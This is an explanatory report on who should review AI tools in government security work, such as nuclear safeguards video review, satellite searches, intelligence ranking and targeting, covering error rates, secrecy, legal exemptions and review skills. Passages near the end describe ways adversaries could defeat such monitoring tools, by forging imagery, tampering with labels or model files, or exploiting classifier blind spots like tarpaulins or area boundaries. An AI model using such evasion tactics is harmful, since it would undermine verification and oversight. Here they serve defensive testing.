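# Who should review AI systems used in government security decisions, and what expertise it takes

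## Which AI tools are at issue, and why do ordinary checks miss them?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with security decisions, meaning decisions about weapons, treaty compliance, intelligence, borders or the use of force. Most of the tools do fairly narrow work, going through more video, imagery or text than any staff could look at and picking out a small part for a person to examine. Reviewing such a tool means finding out how often it errs, what consequences the errors have, and whether the people who use it act lawfully and sensibly on its output. Secrecy makes that hard, and general AI laws don't cover most of these tools.

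Two error rates matter throughout this report. A tool's miss rate is the share of real events of interest that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Whoever sets up the tool can usually reduce misses by lowering the score at which it flags a case, but this increases false alarms. The right setting therefore depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which vary greatly between uses.

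### Four uses

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and measurements that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs them worldwide, maintained over 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, by its own count. Inspectors have to review the footage to verify that nobody has had undeclared access to the material or misused the plant. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, by Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, proposes adding models that recognise objects, track them and flag relevant activity. Such a tool selects stretches of video for an inspector, who decides whether anything in them needs explaining. One built for Euratom, the EU's safeguards inspectorate, can cut 700 events in six months to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen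 nuclear safeguards*. A false alarm wastes some of the inspector's time, but a miss may mean that nobody looks closely at the moment when material left the building. An IAEA presentation on AI for safeguards lists a need to penalise false negatives (misses) and states that AI will not replace inspectors.

Searching satellite images for undeclared weapons facilities is a similar job with worse odds. The tool outputs a list of locations, usually with a score for each. Imagery analysts decide which ones deserve a closer look, and officials above them decide whether to ask for an inspection, accuse a government or do something more drastic. Suppose a search area is divided into a million image tiles, ten of which contain a facility. A tool with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would find nine of them and also flag about a thousand harmless tiles. An analyst could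 dismiss most of those in a few minutes each. A false alarm does the most damage when it survives every later check and becomes a charge against another state, while a miss leaves a weapons programme running undetected. Governments publish very little about how such tools perform. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* document, on AI for nuclear verification, credits AI with better data analysis and footage review in general terms.

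A third group of tools ranks or summarises intelligence, producing outputs such as ordered lists of leads, digests of many documents or possible matches for a face. An analyst decides what goes into a report, and the officials who read it may never learn that software chose the material. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, gave the Senate two American examples in a statement (Patel 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security mapped protestors' online connections with a product called Tangles, whose maker advertises that it can infer people's "sentiments". The FBI's face search returns up to 50 candidates for an agent to sort through. If a tool ranks the right lead too low, the lead is overlooked and nobody notices the mistake. Ranking a wrong lead high turns investigators towards an innocent person, and the error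 can spread because the Homeland Security office sends its reports to tens of thousands of police.

Other tools propose people or objects for action, such as a strike, an arrest or a refusal at the border. In *The Double Black Box*, an essay for Just Security, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks gives the example of the US Defense Department using computer vision to find threatening activity, and ultimately potential targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage. A commander decides what to do about a marked vehicle or person. A miss can leave troops exposed to an attack, and a false alarm can lead to the killing of someone who posed no threat. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a problem in all four uses, but it does most harm here. A 2023 department directive on autonomy in weapons restates an older policy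 that whoever commands or operates such a weapon must apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Patel (2025) complains in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that the policy does not define "appropriate" or name who should define it.

### Testing, audit and oversight

The FBI's face search also shows how three activities that people tend to lump together come apart.

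Test and evaluation means measuring how well a tool performs under stated conditions, before and after it goes into use. The FBI measured how often the system found a person who was in its database, but in only one scenario. It did not measure false alarms, reasoning that the system produced leads, not identifications, so a false positive could not occur.

An audit is a systematic check of a tool and its use against stated criteria, done by someone other than the developer or user. According to Patel, a 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI's testing gave "an incomplete view of the system's accuracy". The auditors could see this without rerunning the tests, but they had to know which tests a competent agency would have run.

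In oversight, a standing institution with legal power examines whether an agency acts lawfully and properly. In 2022 the Homeland Security inspector general found that the department's intelligence office lacked comprehensive policies to ensure that its staff protected privacy when they collected open-source material. That finding would hold however accurate the software was. An agency can use a tool that passes its tests for an unlawful purpose, or follow every rule while relying on a tool that barely works.

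Civilian agencies in the United States already report testing before deployment separately from independent review. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires them to answer a separate question about each for deployed high-impact tools.

An independent reviewer does not rely on the reviewed agency for appointment, pay, access to evidence or permission to publish findings. Few reviewers meet all four conditions. The major US national security agencies have appointed chief AI officers, whom Patel calls dual-hatted because they must promote AI inside the agency and also ensure that the tools are well tested and respect rights. These officers can examine classified systems, but the agency appoints them, pays them and controls what they publish. An agency has no say over a university researcher's appointment,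 pay or publications, but it decides what evidence the researcher sees. Both arrangements have some value, but it would be a mistake to count either as independent review without saying which conditions it fails to meet.

### Why errors stay hidden

In most markets, a bad product eventually gets caught when somebody sues, a reporter finds the victims, a competing laboratory publishes a test, or customers take their money elsewhere. Each of these checks depends on information that security agencies withhold.

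People can sue over an algorithm's decision only if they know about it, and those it flags may learn only that an officer stopped them or that a visa did not come through. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argues that government secrecy and vendors' secrecy about their products together prevent plaintiffs and independent auditors from examining training data and decision processes. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. Deeks thinks judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret, would nonetheless ask about a tool's training data and error rates before approving the surveillance of a particular person. Patel is unsure that they would, and points out that one large programme, which targeted nearly 300,000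 people or entities abroad in 2024, does not need a court order for each target.

Journalists sometimes get past the secrecy, and Deeks's book on the subject describes two cases in which public pushback made agencies change their plans for AI. But the public can only object to a plan it has heard of, and an error rate inside a classified programme is harder to report on than the programme's existence. Rival researchers have even more difficulty, because to repeat a test they need the tool and a set of cases with known answers, and the agency holds both.

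The agency buying a tool has access that everyone else lacks, but it is also the user, and agencies have not always checked the tools they use. According to Patel, an inspector general found in 2017 that Homeland Security had not measured whether its social media screening programmes worked, and government auditors found in 2021 that the FBI did not track which outside face recognition systems its employees were using. Vendors may also overstate what their products do, or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. Misses are the hardest errors to discover. A wrongly accused person may complain, but an undetected shipment of nuclear material produces no complaint or record, so even a diligent agency learns about its misses only if it sets out to measure them.

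### The double black box

Deeks calls this situation the "double black box". The inner box is the model, because users, and often its programmers, cannot follow how it reached a recommendation. The outer box is the agency, whose classified work Congress and the courts already struggle to check. Using such a model inside such an agency makes the old problems of oversight worse. Government lawyers must judge whether an operation is lawful without being able to trace the data behind it. Legislators may not know whether an important intelligence report came from an AI tool, and so may not know which failures to investigate. When something goes wrong, it is harder to say who was at fault.

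The two boxes are not equally hard to open, though. A reviewer can measure even a completely opaque model's miss rate by running it on cases with known answers. The outer box is the main obstacle to that test, because it determines who may hold the cases and run them. The inner box matters more to a lawyer who has to know why the tool picked a particular person and whether the reason was permissible.

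Martin Lederman of Georgetown raised a more basic doubt at a panel on the book, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. He asked whether AI, assuming it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the other secret techniques that intelligence agencies use. Perhaps it doesn't, but that argument depends entirely on the assumption of accuracy, which outsiders cannot check.

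She first proposes a statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action, along with regular reports to Congress and a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Patel agrees that reporting would be an improvement, but sees a problem with the covert action model. Rules on covert action and the use of military force assume that a discrete event triggers notice, whereas a tool that supports battlefield command may run continuously and produce a stream of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs require notice, and it is doubtful that members and their staff could evaluate the material. A permanent expert staff would help them evaluate it. Congress could probably settle what must be reported, too, by requiring notice when an agency fields a tool or learns of a failure, rather than for each output.

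Deeks also wants the executive to explain publicly why and how it uses AI. Patel is not optimistic, given the agencies' habits, and warns that the explanations could be boilerplate.

The weakest part of the programme is its reliance on people whom the executive can replace. Deeks looks to government lawyers for early advice on whether to use a tool at all, but Lederman said at the same panel that intelligence staff now have to give the president the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs. Deeks also counts technology companies among the possible outside checks, though by the time of the panel she had become more pessimistic about them, and later events support her pessimism. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe how the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous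 weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies, with limited waivers, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy.

### The exemptions in law

General AI legislation could in principle make up for some of this, but in the European Union and the United States it mostly does not cover security agencies.

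The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds for any type of organisation, so a private contractor doing such work for a ministry is also outside the Act. But a face recognition system that also serves ordinary policing is not wholly exempt, because its use is not exclusive to those purposes. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The exclusion is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text dated 30 July.

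The American counterpart is the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, which requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and publish them where practicable. The Act exempts the Defense Department from the inventory section only, but it exempts every element of the intelligence community from the entire Act. The U.S. Code prints these exemptions under *Responsibility of Director*. Other agencies may withhold protected law enforcement and national security information. The inventory requirement lasts five years, until early 2028.

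In the latest reporting round, whose deadlines ran to April 2026, OMB exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence community from the AI inventory. It also exempted AI that forms part of a "national security system", a category that covers intelligence activities and classified systems in any agency. Both exemptions still appear to be in force. By contrast, OMB forbids civilian agencies to withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or conceal inefficiency, and they must publish how many safeguards they have waived even for tools they keep off the public list.

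Some rules do apply to security agencies. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires intelligence agencies to track the performance of their AI systems, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in the legislation database AGORA. The same act orders a standard assessment framework for the models that the Pentagon uses, according to the legal institute LawAI. The executive's June 2026 memorandum rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which had prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the new text, mainly because it keeps commanders accountable. The memorandum also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within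 90 days, to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". That deadline passed in early September, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

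## What must a review establish, and what skills does that take?

Euratom's video tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer, is a good case for working out what a review involves, because its makers have published more about it than security agencies usually publish about their systems. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, built it for Euratom's inspectors, who are now introducing it at nuclear installations across the EU.

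### How the video tool works

Euratom's inspectors review the recordings in Luxembourg, and hardly any of the images matter. In the older method, which *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* describes, the inspector marks an area of the camera's view, such as a doorway or the edge of a storage pond, and the software picks out moments when the image in that area changes. This shortens the review, but the software picks out a worker walking past as readily as a cask of spent fuel leaving the building.

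With the new tool, the inspector teaches the software which changes matter. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two parts. A large vision model, already trained on other images, converts each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar numbers. A much smaller classifier uses those numbers to label the picture relevant or not relevant. Only the classifier has to learn from safeguards footage, so it can work with few labelled examples.

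Each camera gets its own classifier, or several if the inspector watches more than one area of its view. The objects and activities of interest differ greatly between facilities, and nobody has a ready-made model that recognises them. Labelling is also a bottleneck, as Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explained in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, an earlier paper on the approach. The footage is too sensitive to send to outside labelling firms, so the inspectors have to label it themselves.

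The tool therefore reduces the number of images the inspector has to label. It uses active learning, which *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) explains for wildlife cameras. A person labels a small random batch of images, and the computer trains a first model on it. An algorithm then picks the images whose labels would help most, often those whose predicted labels are least certain, and the person labels them. The cycle repeats until the model is accurate enough or the person has labelled a set number of images. The tool also uses label propagation, which generally means copying a label from one image to others that closely resemble it. One label from the inspector can then cover a long run of almost identical frames.

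Both shortcuts create work for a reviewer. If an algorithm chose the images because they were difficult, they are not a random sample, so the model's score on them does not estimate its error rate on ordinary footage. And if an inspector mislabels one image, propagation can copy the mistake to many others.

### What the validation can prove

According to the Joint Research Centre, the models learn quickly from limited data and then go through long testing and validation with the inspectors. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates, so the people who will depend on the tool helped test it. The Commission has publicised a drop from 700 events to 11 in six months and says the tool still spots "everything that matters" and ensures "complete reliability". Neither the Commission's account nor the paper's abstract gives the number of cameras, real events or misses.

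Of the paper's sixteen authors, five work for the JRC, four for the Commission department that houses Euratom's inspectors, six for the IAEA and one for a university in Valencia. Because nearly all of them come from the developer or from the two inspectorates that review such footage, their work is test and evaluation rather than an audit. They are well placed to do it, because they have the recordings and know what a suspicious movement looks like, and inspectors have good reason to fear a tool that misses things.

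A fall from 700 events to 11 is good evidence about workload, but it doesn't show whether the program missed any harmful events, since picking 11 at random would achieve the same reduction. To find out, somebody has to go through the other 689 events and check whether they were harmless.

Suppose the inspectors did that, found exactly 11 real events in the half-year, and saw that the tool had flagged every one. How low must its miss rate be? If the true miss rate is *p* and the events are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A statistician looks for the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

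*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Real events, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Time needed at 11 events per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 6 months |
| 59 | 5% | 2.7 years |
| 299 | 1% | 13.6 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 136 years |

A tool that misses almost one event in four could therefore still have a perfect record on 11 events. To support a claimed miss rate of 1 percent, the inspectors would need nearly 14 years of footage like this without a miss. If the tool missed one event, they would need 473 events.

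The 24 percent bound may be too low, because some of the 11 flagged events may not have been real. The Commission says the tool identifies periods in which relevant activities *may* have occurred. If only five of the 11 events were real, the bound would rise to 45 percent.

Checking only a sample of the dismissed events works badly when real events are rare. If the inspectors check 299 of the 689 at random and find no real events, they still cannot rule out, at the 95 percent level, that there are five among the rest. With 11 true flags, five missed events would mean a miss rate of 5 in 16, or 31 percent. To rule out even one missed event, the inspectors would have to check 655 of the 689, which would save little work compared with checking them all.

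Combining results from many cameras gets to 299 events sooner, but every camera has its own classifier, so the resulting miss rate is an average. If a hundred cameras record equal numbers of events, an average miss rate of 1 percent could mean a hundred equally good classifiers, or 99 perfect ones and one that misses everything. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If each had its own classifier and each classifier needed 299 events, the review would need over 400,000 real events, more than any inspectorate will have. A more practical review would test the whole training procedure on a random sample of cameras, report the worst results along with the average, and briefly check each new classifier with a few staged events.

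None of these calculations covers deliberate concealment. Nearly all the real events in ordinary footage are routine movements that the plant operator has declared and has no reason to hide. An operator who is diverting material can choose the time, route, lighting and container. If a classifier fails on casks under a tarpaulin, and tarpaulins appear in 1 percent of routine movements, its measured miss rate will be about 1 percent, but it will miss every cask that an operator who knows about the weakness covers with a tarpaulin.

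Inspectors miss things too. Attention fails when someone goes through 700 events, nearly all of them dull, and a tool with a 5 percent miss rate might still do better than a tired inspector. The fair comparison is between inspectors with and without the tool, on the same footage. Some published results compare new methods with old ones. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, tested an IAEA system that follows spent fuel casks from the ponds to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. They found its detection accuracy "far superior" to that of the usual motion detection. This is encouraging, but it compares the system with other software, and an inspector using that software would also have applied some judgement.

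Other published figures measure different things. In their paper on deep learning for surveillance review, Thomas and colleagues reported a mean average precision of 92.9 percent at finding casks, using a set of 475 images. That measure combines how many of the objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct. It applies to single images, whereas a cask crossing a hall appears in many frames, and the software needs to catch it in only some of them. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes acceptance tests of the program IAEA inspectors now use to view footage. Inspectors confirmed that it had the features they required and would save them time. Those are sensible things to ask users, but their answers don't show what the program overlooks.

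### When violations are rare

When real targets are rare, most flags can be wrong, as in the satellite search, so a review has to work out how likely a flag is to be right. In an invented case, a tool screens 10,000 sites, five of which are violating a treaty. It detects 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites, so on average it flags 4.75 violators and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent sites. Only about 5 of the roughly 105 flags are right. An official who heard that the tool was "95 percent reliable" might think a flagged site was 95 percent likely to be guilty, when the actual likelihood is about 5 percent.

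Overall accuracy doesn't help here either, because this tool classifies 99 percent of sites correctly, while a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.95 percent correctly.

A second check can make the flags much more reliable. If analysts examined all 105 sites using different evidence and had the same error rates as the tool, they would keep about 4.5 of the violators and one innocent site, so more than four in five of the remaining flags would be correct. But this depends on the analysts making different mistakes from the tool. If they look at the same image and know that the tool flagged it, they will probably confirm many of its errors.

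A developer can easily measure the false alarm rate because innocent sites are plentiful, but a detection rate of 95 percent is harder to establish because there are few known violators. If a tool found all five known cases of some violation, the same formula as before would allow a miss rate of up to 45 percent. Anyone who claims 95 percent detection of a very rare event has probably tested the tool on something else, such as simulated cases or a more common activity that looks similar, and a reviewer should find out what it was.

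### Seven tasks and the skills they need

The statistics are only part of the review. The table lists the other tasks and, for each, a question a reviewer would ask about the Euratom tool.

| Task | A question about the Euratom tool | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | How many real events did the test include, and had the model already learned from any of them? | Statistics |
| Model failure | Does the classifier respond to the cask, or to a lamp that is always on when a cask moves? | Machine learning |
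| Realistic cases | What would a diversion look like at this plant? | Nuclear or imagery knowledge |
| Tampering and deception | Could someone alter the footage, the labels or the scene so that the tool misses a movement? | Security engineering |
| Operator behaviour | Do inspectors still look at footage that the tool did not flag? | Human factors |
| Lawful use | Do the safeguards agreements permit this use of the recordings? | Law |
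| Evidence handling | Which version of the classifier produced each result? | Audit practice |

**Test design.** *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, by Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) at four US national laboratories, explains why the standard test method fails in this field. Developers normally set aside a random share of the data, build the model on the rest and then test it on the reserved share. When events are rare, that share may contain too few of them to represent what the tool will encounter. Developers short of data also tend to test, adjust the model and test again on the same cases. Information about those cases leaks into the design, and the scores rise although the tool is no better on new data. Video makes this worse because frames recorded seconds apart are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test images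 into the training set. A statistician would instead split the footage by date, for example by training on the first three months and testing on the next three.

The choice of measure matters as well. Anderson and colleagues report on three techniques for a language model that sorts scientific abstracts by field, part of an effort to follow nuclear research abroad. All three had an accuracy of 67 to 69 percent. Their coverage, meaning how often the set of answers the model treated as plausible included the right one, varied much more, from 70 to 83 percent. That difference is large for an analyst who wants to know when to doubt the model. The technique with the best coverage also took over three and a half hours to run, while each of the others took less than three minutes.

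**Model failure.** A machine learning specialist looks for conditions that make an accurate model much less accurate. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's work on spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time, adding noise cut one model's accuracy from 84 to 25 percent. A version the laboratory had modified to withstand noise fell from 88 to 41 percent. A dirty lens or a failing lamp could have a similar effect on a model that analyzes surveillance camera images.

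Models can also give right answers for wrong reasons. Sandia National Laboratories built Limbo, a collection of real and computer-generated pictures of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* warns, based on the Limbo study, that vision models can learn features irrelevant to the target. For example, a model that has learned the background behind the containers will do well only until someone moves the containers.

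The spectrogram work also produced a misleading explanation. The researchers used a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Experts on the signals expected the highlights to form vertical stripes, and they sometimes did for a model that had so far learned only from ordinary photographs. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the model was classifying the spectrograms as "curtains", a category from its photograph collection. A signals expert would have approved the explanation, and only somebody who knew the model's history could see what was wrong. The Euratom tool also builds on a pretrained model, so its reviewers should ask about that model's history.

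Failures can also develop later, for example when an operator repaints a floor, installs a new crane or nudges a camera, and the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Anderson and colleagues recommend monitoring the distribution of a tool's scores once it is in use, because a shift can show that the tool needs retraining. An outsider's ability to do this work depends on their access to the model, though some tests need only its outputs.

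**Realistic cases.** Somebody has to decide what the tool should be able to find, and a statistician cannot do this. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles for satellite images: few historical examples, many possible routes to a weapon, restrictions on sensitive pictures, and the long time experts need for labelling. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* explains that Sandia made the computer-generated Limbo pictures because public images of safeguards objects are rare. Such images are reasonable for training a model, but they contain only the variations their makers thought of. A January 2025 workshop at the IAEA recommended that the agency try synthetic data while checking how well it works in practice, and build its own benchmarks for satellite image analysis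 under safeguards conditions.

For a fixed camera, the inspectorate could stage events. The plant might move an empty cask at an unusual hour, by an unusual route or partly out of view, on dates that the people testing the tool do not know. Even a few such cases would be valuable, because ordinary footage has nothing like them. An experienced inspector would have to design them, and would probably include movements that nobody thought of when labelling the training images.

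That last group is a weak point of the Euratom design. A classifier trained to separate relevant from irrelevant pictures at one doorway has no clear basis for judging something unlike either. The IAEA workshop suggested exploring multimodal models, which handle both images and text, to detect unexpected movements. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes ongoing work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on surveillance review with models of this type. Broader models may notice more, but they are harder to test because there are more things they might do.

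**Tampering and deception.** In treaty verification, the other side may be trying to defeat the tool, which most software tests don't account for. Parada and colleagues warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate a rival. They note that the idea is older than AI, citing a Swedish state agency that covered a government headquarters with trees and fields on aerial photographs. A security engineer would ask how the inspectorate knows that an image came from the claimed camera or satellite, who can change labels or replace a model file, and what an insider could learn about the tool's weak spots. With the Euratom tool, somebody who knew the boundaries of the area of interest could try to keep a movement just outside them. Testing for this means letting a capable person try to cheat, with at least as much knowledge as a real adversary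 could get.

### What happens to the people who use the tool

Inspectors and analysts are supposed to catch the tool's mistakes, so a review has to find out whether they do. Automation bias can lead them to fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission) or to follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission). *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects evidence of both from medicine, aviation and defence. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, and the paper is mainly about nuclear safety regulators who use AI to check documents.

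The best numbers on how wrong computer advice affects people's judgment come from medicine. In controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after consulting the system in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Trainee doctors reading heart traces were right 57 percent of the time, but only 48 percent when researchers had deliberately made the software's output wrong. In a large randomised study in 13 US states, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added to the biased AI, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Experts are generally less susceptible to wrong advice than novices, but they are sometimes misled too.

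People are also poor judges of their own behaviour. In one research programme, pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but later did so in the simulator. If inspectors tell a reviewer that they always check the footage themselves, their statements are therefore weak evidence that they do.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis found that unwarranted trust in the system's classifications was a primary cause. It attributed that trust more to development, training and organisational culture than to the crews, who had too little practice checking the system's identifications themselves.

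Footage review is slower and carries a different risk. Stein argues that time to think removes some of the pressure to accept a machine's answer, but lets habits form over months or years. If a tool has nearly always been right, checking it starts to seem like wasted effort, and people who no longer review material by hand gradually lose the ability. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is still limited, so part of this is a forecast. Most of the medical figures also concern people who accepted bad advice, while the greater worry with the Euratom tool is omission, because an inspector who looks at 11 events instead of 700 has far fewer chances to notice that something is missing.

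The design of the software can still lead to commission errors. The IAEA's cask-tracking system can save inspectors time by filling in a report template with a list of predefined activities. An inspector who starts with a completed list needs a reason only to change it, rather than a reason for every entry, as with a blank page. For important findings, where an undetected error would be serious, Stein would have a qualified person make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output, though this would use up much of the time that the tool saves.

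A reviewer can measure the human side with blind tests. Staff insert staged events into the recordings without telling the inspector, then count how many reach the final report, which captures both the tool's misses and the inspector's. If the tool flags 95 percent of real events and the inspector wrongly dismisses one true flag in ten, together they catch 85.5 percent. A technical test of the tool alone would not measure that combined rate. The formula for the upper bound applies here too, so a few insertions a year are weak evidence, but staged events are much easier to accumulate than real ones. Stein also suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how thoroughly they check it. A falling rate of disagreement may mean that the tool has improved, but that is unlikely if reviewers are also detecting a smaller share of inserted errors.

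### Law and evidence

A lawyer must first establish what the agency may use the tool for. The IAEA workshop recommended policies that fit the agency's legal mandates and its safeguards agreements, and ruled out letting AI recommend safeguards conclusions. If a tool picks out people, the lawyer must also ask whether the agency had authority to collect the data and whether the reason for selecting someone was permissible. The answers affect the technical work. If the law forbids treating one group worse than another, the statistician needs separate error rates for each group, which requires many more test cases.

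An auditor makes sure that the results refer to the tool in use. This is harder when inspectors can retrain the software themselves, because a test of last month's classifier is weak evidence of how today's performs. The record has to include the model's version, the score at which it flags an event, the footage, and the names of the people who labelled the footage. Somebody also has to keep the test cases away from everyone who trains the model, or the leakage problem returns.

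The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reached similar conclusions about a different use of AI. It brought regulators, plant operators and technologists together to work through a mock case of a tool that detects anomalies in reactor data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants suggested independent verification of data, records that let an auditor trace it, and tight limits to keep the tool within the conditions it was trained on. They also concluded that for uses with serious safety consequences, being able to explain the AI's output is not enough, and they wanted additional barriers, such as physical models or fixed rules that can confirm or contradict the result.

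### Train the experts or build a team?

Few people have all these skills, but separate reports from seven specialists would not be enough, because the tasks depend on each other. Each specialist working alone could approve a misleading result. For example, a statistician may be satisfied with a test of 299 events and no misses, until a nuclear inspector notices that 250 of the events are the same weekly crane movement, so the test covered far fewer than 299 different situations. A security engineer may then point out that an adversary would avoid using the crane.

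The organisations that build these tools already use teams with mixed expertise. The Joint Research Centre's safeguards laboratory combines nuclear science, electronics, optics, robotics, digital imaging and machine learning, according to *Advanced Safeguards Measurement, Monitoring and Modelling Laboratory*. The IAEA workshop recommended cross-functional teams for developing AI applications. It would be odd to require a narrower range of skills from the people who check the work. The seven review tasks don't require seven people, since one person may cover both statistics and machine learning, and a good auditor may know the relevant law. Four or five people seems a realistic minimum for reviewing a tool with serious consequences.

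Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, and warns that each team member may assume somebody else has checked. The same research found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, and that having to follow a procedure protected them less. So each task in a review should have one named person accountable for it.

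The members still have to understand each other, which takes training. Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise wanted AI developers to have an in-depth understanding of nuclear operations, and nuclear staff to have expertise in the AI tools they adopt. That is the right goal, but an agency with a limited budget has to decide which group to train first, and there seems to be no study that compares the two options.

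Subject experts often already have the necessary access, and they know what a violation might look like, which takes years to learn and is only partly written down. The Euratom tool shows that inspectors can learn to train a classifier, but operating a tool is much easier than evaluating it. An inspector who has labelled the images and watched the model improve may be especially unlikely to suspect that it learned the wrong thing, and the "curtains" model would have passed an expert's inspection. Subject experts are also often the tool's users, and therefore not independent of the agency.

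AI specialists bring skills that apply to many tools. Someone who knows how leakage inflates a score can look for it in both a video classifier and a face search. But they may run a flawless test on the wrong cases. They can learn the vocabulary of the nuclear fuel cycle in weeks, but this won't enable them to think of a diversion route that an experienced inspector would find obvious.

An agency should probably start by training the subject experts. They need only know enough to specify realistic cases, run staged tests, notice when a tool's behaviour changes and recognise a claim that the data cannot support. They could learn the miss-rate formula in an afternoon, and with that alone they could spot many overstated claims. Specialists should continue to design the tests and analyse model failures, and they can divide their time among several agencies and tools.

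## Can the government test its own AI tools?

The experts an agency trains to test its own AI still work for the organisation whose tool they are judging. How much this matters depends partly on whether the testers work in the agency that uses the tool, in a separate test office of the same department, or in another department.

### Why test from inside?

The main advantage of in-house testing is that cleared staff can run a tool on the real recordings, reports and images, while an outsider has to wait for a clearance and may then get only a sanitised sample. Some faults show up only in the real setting. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives the example of an AI tool that is connected to files its user is not authorised to read and may reveal their contents in a summary. Testing for that requires the agency's actual files and access permissions.

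Insiders can also review changes quickly. Euratom's inspectors can retrain a classifier themselves, so an outside panel that met twice a year would usually be reviewing an old version. The same piece recommends constant monitoring, with clear thresholds for pausing or removing a tool, and only people on site can do that.

The argument against letting an agency test its own tools is that its testers share budgets, deadlines and superiors with the people who chose the tool. A tester who finds a high miss rate may hold up a programme that their own boss has promised to deliver. Even without falsifying a result, an agency can pick an easy test, or decide that a certain kind of error doesn't count, as the FBI did with false alarms in its face search.

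People inside an agency have different interests, though. An inspector or a pilot who relies on a tool has good reason to learn its faults, while a programme manager is more likely to worry about delivering it on time. A tester who answers to the users is therefore probably freer to report bad news than one who answers to the programme manager.

### The agency's own testers

In October 2024 the Biden White House issued detailed rules for this kind of testing, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. They covered any AI that was part of a national security system, including tools already in use. The rules banned some uses. For others, classed as "high-impact", the agency had to test the tool and take other precautions. The table gives the main examples.

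| Area | Barred | Presumed high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of individuals | Tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | Classifying someone as a security threat, where this could affect their liberty, job or immigration status |
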